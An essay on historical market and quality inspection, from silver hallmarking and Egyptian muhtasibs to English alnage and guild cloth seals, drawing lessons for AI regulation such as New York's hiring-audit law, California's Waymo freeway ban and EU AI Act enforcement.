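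### When cheating pays

A seller who cares only about money has no reason to cheat if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F is what the punishment costs him and G is what he gains by cheating.

A silversmith who made a 25-ounce coffee pot slightly below the legal standard would save a fifth of an ounce of silver, worth about a shilling. If the pot contained £4 of work, he would lose 80 shillings when the assay office smashed it. The fraud would therefore be unprofitable if the office caught just over one such pot in 80. The law required him to send in every pot, so a careful assayer would catch a far larger share than that.

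It was much harder to catch silversmiths who avoided the assay. A "duty dodger", who paid tax on a two-ounce dish and moved its hallmarks to a 25-ounce coffee pot, saved 11 shillings and sixpence. The chance of punishment needed to deter him depends on the penalty:

| Cost of the punishment | Chance of punishment needed for each pot |
|---|---|
| £5 | More than 1 in 9 |
| £50 | More than 1 in 87 |
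| £500 | More than 1 in 870 |

According to the collectors' site silvercollection.it, the penalty for moving marks was a £500 fine or, later, transportation (banishment to a colony), but the practice seems to have been fairly widespread. Many silversmiths apparently thought their chance of being punished was less than 1 in 870.

Others may not have expected to pay the full amount. A man with only £100 to lose cannot pay a £500 fine, so the chance of punishment would have to be about 1 in 174 to deter him. Raising the fine to £5,000 would make no difference to him unless he also feared prison.

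### Death for a false mark

In the late 1750s Parliament made it a capital crime to counterfeit a hallmark. It is hard to tell whether this deterred anyone, because the tax on silver ended in 1758, which removed a strong reason to fake or move marks.

Forgery remained a worry. Assay Office London describes nineteenth-century penalties for forging punches, possessing fraudulent wares without good cause and altering pieces that were already marked. The rule on possession probably helped officials more than a harsher sentence would have, because they no longer had to catch the forger at work.

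The Irish Parliament chose milder penalties. Its act of 1783, in the Irish Statute Book, punished counterfeiting a punch for gold wares with seven years' transportation, a fine or prison. Moving a mark from one piece to another carried the same penalties.

Very severe penalties can go unused because people are reluctant to impose them. A goldsmith might not report a colleague who could hang for the offence, and a jury might acquit him. English juries in this period sometimes deliberately undervalued stolen goods to save a thief from the gallows. If a punishment becomes ten times as severe but courts impose it on only one in 20 of the people they would have punished before, the expected punishment falls by half.

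The death penalty also gives a forger no reason to stop, because if he could hang for his first false punch, he risks nothing worse by making ten more. Al-Shayzari's muhtasib began with a warning, so he always had a heavier penalty available.

An AI regulator could face a similar difficulty. If its only power were to shut down a service with millions of users, it would probably hesitate to use that power for anything less than a disaster, and companies would know this.

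### Hiring tools in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could in theory cost $547,500.

The auditor reports the result as an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer only to publish the figure.

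For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers in the months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have posted their reports where the students couldn't find them. An employer could also decide that its tool was exempt. For example, the law covers a tool if its score counts for more than any other factor, so two employers can use identical software and only one needs an audit. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the law required one, which the researchers call "null compliance".

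Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have chosen not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fine. An employer with a bad result could therefore be safer breaking the law by not publishing it. Egypt's Dar al-'Iyar avoided this problem by forgiving merchants who brought in bad weights and bought new ones.

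Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they could find by early November 2024, and had only 44 reports covering 116 audits.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, but a candidate who never learns that software rejected her cannot complain about it. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department.

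The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews began with published audits, so they were a poor way to find employers who had hidden theirs.

Suppose complying costs an employer $50,000 a year, including legal advice. Breaking the law would still be cheaper unless the chance of being fined for a full year was above 9% at the highest daily rate, or 27% at the lowest. A working complaints line and staff who knew what to look for would help more than a larger fine.

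The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could show how much weight a recruiter gives a score in practice, which a published audit cannot. However, an employer with advance notice could prepare for the demonstration.

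Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The title comes from a social media post by the commissioner, Sam Levine, which serves as a warning, much like the whip at the muhtasib's booth. Employers will probably take the warning more seriously once they see the department fine someone.

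### Waymo and the freeways

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a driverless car company's permits without banning its cars altogether. On November 11, 2026, it barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. The restriction covers Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

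*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two recent incidents that the DMV cited. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. A driver filmed another on Highway 280 trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already taken corrective action over construction zones, but its cars kept entering them, so the DMV declared an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that its cars hit nothing.

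The DMV didn't have to wait for an injury, and it stopped only the kind of driving in which the fault had appeared. As of November 18, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

The same article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, a complete ban could have caused more injuries than it prevented, because many passengers would have gone back to human drivers. But a good overall average is weak evidence of how the cars perform in construction zones, so it is not a strong argument against the narrower restriction.

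KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problem. The company loses business until then, so it has a good reason to fix the fault quickly. The DMV then has to decide what counts as proof of a fix, since a rare fault might not reappear until the cars had met thousands of closures. Simulations and staged closures could provide many of these encounters if they resembled real roadworks.

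Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and it may also have wanted to avoid a similar incident in another state while the story was in the news. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was the company's second freeway halt there that year.

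By November 30 Waymo had issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026), and one of them had no fix yet. A fleet owner can often correct a software fault by sending every car an update, much faster than officials in Egypt could call in the merchants' weights. But until a fix exists, a recall only identifies the danger, and the company or the regulator has to decide whether and where the cars can keep driving.

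Waymo was easier to catch than an employer with a biased hiring tool, because anyone on the road can film a car with the company's name on it. A rejected candidate sees only her own rejection, so she can't compare it with how the tool treated other applicants.

### What European inspectors can demand

The EU's AI Act allows stronger inspections than Local Law 144. Each member state appoints authorities to supervise high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Under Article 74, a provider must give these authorities full access to its documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and their other checks have proved insufficient.

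EU product law also lets these authorities inspect companies without notice and buy samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to do both remotely. An official could therefore open an ordinary customer account and compare the service with the one described in the company's documents.

If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, Article 79 requires it to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within no more than 15 working days. Withdrawal stops the company from supplying the system to anyone new. A recall also covers existing customers and can mean disabling the system. If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Article 82 also allows action against a system that complies with the Act but endangers people, so a valid certificate would not rule out action.

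Most of these powers have little to enforce yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for hiring tools and other stand-alone uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, and the Act scheduled its enforcement powers to begin on August 2, 2026. It can demand information from a developer and, if the answers are insufficient, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would work for a model that runs only on the developer's computers. If people had already downloaded copies, the developer could stop offering the model but could not delete those copies.

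The maximum fine for most breaches of the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower figure in each case.

This difference could tempt a company to lie. Suppose a company with a turnover of €2 billion has broken the rules. If it admits this, it pays €60 million. If it lies and the authority finds out, it pays another €20 million, or €80 million in all. Lying would be cheaper on average if the authority exposed fewer than three-quarters of such lies.

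Article 99 offers a way around this, because authorities must consider how far a company cooperated and whether it reported the breach itself. If an authority fined an honest company €10 million and a liar €80 million, it would need to expose only slightly more than one lie in eight for lying to bring the higher fine on average.

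## How inspection regimes decayed, and whether they had worked

Good tests and well-chosen penalties achieve little if inspectors have no time to use them or their income no longer depends on inspecting well. Both problems weakened historical regimes. Historians also disagree about whether some inspectors ever improved the goods people bought.

### Three inspectors for Egypt

Under the Mamluks, Cairo's muhtasib, or market inspector, was responsible for all of Lower Egypt except Alexandria, which had its own muhtasib. A third muhtasib, at Fustat, the older city beside Cairo, covered all of Upper Egypt, which stretches for hundreds of miles along the Nile. An inspector who worked eight hours a day and spent ten minutes in each shop would need three weeks to visit 1,000 shops, not counting travel.

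He therefore needed deputies. According to the historian al-Maqrizi, they had to inspect the harisa makers' meat, stop ships from carrying unsafe loads, warn schoolteachers not to beat children violently, and make water-carriers wear short blue trousers for decency. Al-Maqrizi does not say how many deputies there were, so we cannot tell whether they could have kept up.

Some earlier muhtasibs had too many other jobs. Ya'qub b. Killis, the first chief minister of the Fatimid caliphs, ran the tax and inheritance departments, the ports and two police forces as well as the markets. In his notes to al-Shayzari, Buckley counts five men who combined the office with command of both police forces. Such men cannot have done all this work themselves, which is one reason he calls the post a sinecure, a position with a title and income but few real duties.

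The Geniza papers give a rare view from the traders' side. A geniza is a storeroom for worn-out writings, which Jewish communities keep because they are forbidden to destroy anything that contains the name of God. The one in a synagogue at Fustat also preserved discarded bills, contracts and letters, mostly from the Fatimid period and the decades after it. The historian S. D. Goitein, who based a multi-volume work on them, wrote that the muhtasib "is all but absent from the Geniza papers during the Fatimid period". Goitein added that, according to the textbooks, this official should have represented the government to the people more than any other.

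The people who wrote these papers seldom mentioned the muhtasib, although they worried constantly about the price and supply of wheat and bread, which were among his main responsibilities at the time. Silence is usually weak evidence, since few people write letters about a routine inspection, but these writers had reason to mention him. They did mention minor officials who took small payments, so traders may have known the muhtasib's assistants without ever meeting him. The papers also come mainly from one community, and Goitein's remark is about the Fatimids, so it cannot show how well three muhtasibs managed under the Mamluks.

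AI auditing may also be short of people. No reliable count of qualified AI auditors seems to exist, and Kim and colleagues describe standardised training and accreditation for them as "nascent". Yet the six companies in the White House agreement are due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the most limited audit takes weeks. A team that needs six weeks per audit can complete about eight a year, so it couldn't keep up with even one company that changed its system every month.

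### From inspection to revenue

In Mamluk Egypt, hisba was also the name of a tax that businesses paid to the muhtasib for their licences. Buckley suspects that the tax continued an older Fatimid system, in which every shop needed a licence and paid for it monthly. The Fatimid government abolished a market tax of this kind in 1013, so if he is right, the abolition did not last.

A muhtasib who lived on licence money had a reason to keep every shop open, including the dishonest ones, and men who had bought the office needed the money even more. Fees do not have to spoil an inspection, though, and the English assay offices charged them too.

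The English alnage shows the change more clearly. An alnager examined woollen cloth and fixed a seal to it if it met the official standards of size and quality. Edward I appointed the first alnagers, according to the Institute of Heraldic and Genealogical Studies' *Occupations*. In the fourteenth century the Crown began to tax cloth, and the alnager collected the tax when he sealed the cloth. The Crown later let out much of this work as a "farm", in which a private person paid a fixed rent and kept whatever he collected.

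A farmer who paid £30 a year and collected fourpence on each cloth would have to seal 1,800 cloths to break even. He would lose fourpence on every cloth he refused. Measuring carefully would also reduce his income, because he would have time to seal fewer cloths. He would therefore profit from finding clothiers who avoided the seal, but not from finding bad cloth.

The surviving accounts suggest that some alnagers took little trouble over their work. Many entries contain almost no real information, although historians once hoped to use the figures to measure the size of the cloth industry. An official who did not bother to count cloths accurately probably did not examine them closely either.

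Elizabeth I went further and gave away the penalties. British History Online's *Cloth* summarises a letter from Edward Stafford to the Lord Mayor of London. The queen had rewarded Stafford for his services with the fines of clothiers who made kerseys (a coarse woollen cloth) contrary to the law, and several offenders had already settled with him and gone free. Stafford would have earned nothing if every clothier had obeyed the rules, so he gained most from offenders who paid him and then offended again. It is unclear from the letter whether any of them did so.

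The quality rules formally remained in force until 1699. A law can therefore remain unrepealed long after officials lose interest in its original purpose.

No government appears to have turned AI audits into a tax yet. The closest current risk is that auditors paid per certificate will ask fewer questions, since each certificate then takes less work.

### The price of bread

Checking scales was only part of the muhtasib's job. Al-Shayzari makes him responsible for clear roads, the loads on animals, decency in the public baths and the timing of the call to prayer, and expects him to make sure bakers produce enough bread for the town.

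Baqi al-Khadim al-Aswad, who became muhtasib in Egypt in 1024, lost his post over this last duty. The government had given him a judge's golden turban, a gold sword and a horse with a golden saddle. Bread was scarce that year, and the millers and bakers were making good profits. Baqi ordered them to sell five ratls of coarse bread, or four of fine bread, for a dirham. They locked their mills and shops, which made the shortage worse, and he was out of office the same day.

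Baqi's appointment also included both police forces, so he did not fail for lack of men. Police could punish one baker for using a false weight while the others kept selling, but they could not easily force all the bakers in the city to work at once. To enforce the order, Baqi would probably have needed his own grain to sell.

One failure does not prove that price control was always hopeless. On at least one other occasion, officials pilloried bakers for raising their prices. But the two duties conflicted, because an inspector who urgently needs every bakery working cannot easily close one for selling underweight bread.

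Governments could face the same conflict if they came to depend on the AI systems they supervise. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company could appeal only through an online form. Nothing connects this case to an inspection, but it shows how quickly losing a supplier can harm a customer. A health ministry whose hospitals all relied on one model might hesitate to suspend it.

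There is no documented case of an AI audit regime collapsing because it had too many purposes, but some proposals are very broad. The assessments Kim and colleagues propose cover a system's whole life and include many interviews. They are meant to help an organisation improve and may be voluntary, so overreach would do less damage than it did to Baqi. If the assessor could also close the system down, staff would have a reason to be less frank in the interviews.

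### Cloth that customers wanted

French cloth inspection suffered because its rules were too exact. From 1669, under Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the state set detailed requirements for the dimensions and manufacture of cloth, and its own inspectors enforced them. The rules described fabrics that weavers already made, so a weaver who invented a lighter or cheaper fabric could break them even if his work was good.

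In 1758 Simon Clicquot-Blervache, an industrial inspector, complained that French regulations and guilds fixed goods at a single level of quality, which made them too expensive to compete with foreign goods, especially English ones. In a passage that Ogilvie quotes, he argued that "it is no less advantageous to make mediocre things, or even bad things", provided they were cheap enough to sell. He was arguing for reform and did not measure how many sales France had lost, but his criticism carries some weight because an inspector had more reason to defend the system than to attack it.

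A German weaver, Jacob Zeyher, had the same quarrel with his guild in 1661. The guild refused to seal his cloth because it was "absolutely terrible" and so cheap that it hurt the other members. Zeyher replied that his customers in Offenburg wanted it like that. If they knew what they were getting, the guild seems to have been protecting only its own members.

France eventually found a better arrangement. In 1779 the finance minister Jacques Necker let manufacturers choose whether to follow the rules, and cloth made outside them carried a different mark. This let weavers experiment while customers could still recognise regulated cloth.

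AI rules are more often too vague than too exact, as the unfinished European standards show, but they can still fall behind the technology by covering the wrong things. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on system audits. Only 17 dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI, the kinds most people now use, while 20 dealt with healthcare. The review counted publications rather than audits, and its search ended in November 2024, so the balance may have changed since then.

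They also point out that the EU's AI Act places only two duties directly on general-purpose AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. Providers must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form and cooperate with the authorities. A system could satisfy both duties and still fail whenever its model passed bad instructions to a payment tool.

### Did guild inspection improve quality?

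Richardson (2008) makes a case for the guilds in *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution*. Medieval buyers could not see whether a dye would fade or a blade would snap, and mistakes were expensive. A coat that a craftsman could wear with pride cost about a quarter of his annual disposable income. Fakes were also common. When researchers chemically tested swords that scholars had taken for classic Damascus steel, one in four was counterfeit.

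Richardson argues that guilds solved this problem in two steps. They first inspected their members' work, banned the sale of shoddy goods and punished offenders, which earned the whole guild a good name. They then gave their products a feature that was easy to notice but expensive to copy, such as an unusual colour or weave. Some pewter rang at a particular pitch when tapped with a spoon. A customer hundreds of miles away could therefore recognise the guild's product without knowing who had made it.

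Trade in such goods grew steadily from the eleventh century to the sixteenth, which fits this account but does not prove it, because trade could have grown for other reasons. A distinctive colour also showed only where cloth came from, and the cloth's quality still depended on how strictly the guild inspected it.

Ogilvie, in *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, doubts that guilds were strict. She studied unusually full records of worsted weaving (a branch of the wool trade) in the German state of Württemberg from the late sixteenth century to the late eighteenth. The guilds there imposed many fines for poor quality, but these were smaller than those for any other kind of offence, so a weaver could treat them as a business expense. Merchants soon began to check the cloth themselves when they bought it.

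Ogilvie says enforcement was weak because inspectors did not want to offend fellow guild members and gained nothing by learning to detect hidden faults. One German guild inspector complained in 1660 that the sealing was done very badly, and that "when one says anything about it, one incurs great enmity".

Historians who have a higher opinion of the guilds take the many fines as a sign that inspectors were doing their job, while Ogilvie takes them as a sign that the fines deterred nobody. The number of fines cannot settle this, because a guild that fined 100 weavers might have caught half of the bad cloth or only 1% of it. To find out, someone would have had to test a random sample of the cloth on sale, as the independent engineers did with factory smoke in Gujarat.

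The two sides also mean different things by quality. For Ogilvie, buyers need to know how good a cloth is, and may reasonably prefer a poor one at a low price. Guilds could have informed buyers by sealing the good cloth and leaving the rest on sale unsealed. Many instead confiscated or defaced cloth that failed inspection, or prosecuted the sellers. This pushed cheap cloth into the black market, where its quality varied more and cheated customers had no legal remedy. The argument is convincing for cloth, but less so for medicines, because a cheap, bad medicine can kill.

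Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, objects that Ogilvie treats the Württemberg worsted industry as typical when it was not, and that she underestimates the guilds of England and the Low Countries. Ogilvie's later book, *The European Guilds*, goes far beyond Württemberg, with more than 17,000 observations from across Europe in its two data sets (Schalk 2020). Schalk, who reviewed the book, accepts that guilds often served themselves but finds it too one-sided. He suggests that guild rules may have helped buyers where there was little trade and sellers knew far more than customers, though perhaps not in crowded cities.

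Comparisons between regions support Ogilvie's view, and the Italian quality disputes discussed earlier do too. The West Riding of Yorkshire had the most successful worsted industry in eighteenth-century Europe, without any guild control of quality. Its cloth was known as "cheap and nasty", and merchants and customers judged its quality when they bought it. The women who made Venetian lace and the makers of fine linen in northern Bohemia also had no guilds, yet both groups were known for high quality.

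These cases show that an industry could do well without guild inspection, but not that inspection was useless, since many successful industries had inspectors who worked for merchants, towns or the state. The evidence is strongest against letting a trade inspect itself. The guilds' overall harm is less clear, and a review of *The European Guilds* on the economic history site EH.net asks whether the loss was large.

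### Checking what is easy to check

According to Ogilvie, guild inspectors mostly noticed superficial features of cloth, such as its size. Merchants could measure these themselves, so they learned little from the seal.

An AI audit can become superficial in a similar way. An auditor can quickly confirm that a company has a safety policy, has put someone in charge of it and has filled in the right forms. It takes much longer to find out whether staff follow the policy. New York City officials, for instance, missed most of the problems that state auditors later found in employers' published hiring audits.

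That is only one example, and nobody seems to have measured how common box-ticking is in AI audits. Davis and colleagues note that many practices called audits lack basic features such as an independent auditor. Kim and colleagues report that audits rarely lead to anyone being held accountable. One explanation they cite is that auditors focus on a model's outputs and learn too little about the organisation behind the model.

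Their method tries to correct this by scoring working practices too. But companies could learn to produce documents that score well, just as a weaver could cut his cloth to the right size but use poor yarn. A second team could repeat a random sample of assessments to check whether the scores are reliable.

Even a long-established inspection system can let a serious fault through. Aviation has audited how an aircraft's parts work together since the 1960s, and these audits are now compulsory, yet two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses which found that the updated control software had gone into use without adequate review, and that pilots lacked training to handle the errors it could cause. Such failures are rare in aviation, partly because its audits examine the whole system, which AI auditors have far less experience of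 doing.

### Reputation and repeat custom

Customers can sometimes discipline a seller without any inspector, by taking their business elsewhere. How well this works depends on how often they buy and whether they ever discover a fault:

| Goods | How often the customer buys | Whether the customer discovers a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | Every day or two | Often, if it tastes bad or looks small |
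| Cloth bought by a merchant | Regularly | Usually, by examining it |
| A coat | Every few years | Yes, but slowly |
| Medicine | When ill | Rarely, since patients may recover or die anyway |
| A silver cup | Perhaps once | Hardly ever without an assay |

Suppose a seller makes a shilling of profit on each sale and can make an extra three shillings by cheating a customer. If she notices and never returns, a baker who sold to her every week loses that gain in three weeks. A tailor who sold to her once every five years would take 15 years to lose it, and might have moved away by then.

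Richardson thinks repeat business did little to protect buyers of durable goods. People often bought from travelling merchants they would not see again, and rarely knew who had made the goods. Families might buy a cooking pot once in a lifetime. English judges expected buyers to look after themselves and would not enforce warranties.

This may explain part of the disagreement about guilds. The West Riding's cloth merchants were experts who bought often, so they could do without an inspector. A villager who bought one coat at a fair could not judge its cloth nearly as well, though she benefited if the merchant had chosen carefully.

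Customers of AI companies can judge some aspects of what they buy but not others. A programmer who uses a coding assistant will soon notice if its programs do not run, but she cannot tell whether it keeps her private data. If the same assistant helps a stranger plan a cyberattack, the victims may not be customers, in which case they cannot respond by switching to a competitor.

### What the records leave out

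Surviving records probably make market inspection look more impressive than it was. Fourteen manuscripts of al-Shayzari's manual survive, an unusually large number, so many people evidently thought it worth copying. But scribes could copy its test for saffron whether or not inspectors used it, and manuals don't record how many inspectors did nothing.

Much of the history of silver hallmarking comes from the assay offices that survived. Those in London, Birmingham and Sheffield keep archives and publish accounts of their past, and they have an interest in presenting hallmarking as a success. The offices at Exeter, Newcastle, Chester and Glasgow have closed and can no longer publish their own accounts. The parliamentary inquiry of 1773 into the London office is valuable partly because outsiders conducted it.

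Records can also make inspection look worse than it was. Ogilvie relies heavily on fines and disputes, which show where something went wrong. A weaver who made good cloth because he feared the inspector left no court case. Written rules can't show how well inspection worked either, because guilds often helped to draft them, and talk of quality was a respectable way to justify keeping competitors out.

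The purity of old silver can still be measured, but the surviving pieces may not be typical of what goldsmiths originally sold, because owners melted down a great deal of plate when they needed money or when fashions changed.

### Why hallmarking lasted

The alnage disappeared and most guilds lost their powers, but British assay offices still strike hallmarks. Hallmarking probably survived largely because customers cannot judge the purity of a silver cup by looking at it or by using it for years. Expert buyers and repeat custom, which made cloth inspectors unnecessary, therefore did not replace assayers.

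The standard also left room for new products. Assayers tested a teapot's silver content, not its shape, so makers could follow changes in fashion. Parliament also allowed cheaper grades of gold, and the mark showed the customer which grade she was buying. Ogilvie thinks the guilds should have done something close to this with cloth.

Hallmarking survived the tax on new plate and the "duty dodgers" who evaded it. The assay offices did not become mere tax collectors, perhaps because they still had to test the metal and could be liable for bad silver. Tax farmers usually risked less by sealing bad cloth.

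However, the survival of the British assay offices does not show that they are necessary. British law still requires hallmarks on most precious-metal goods above a certain weight, so sellers cannot stop using the offices. The United States has never had a national system of compulsory assay. Under a 1906 law, American makers may stamp their own silver "sterling", with false stamping an offence, and Americans still buy silver. Testing random samples of silver on sale in both countries would be a better guide to what the British offices achieve than their survival is.
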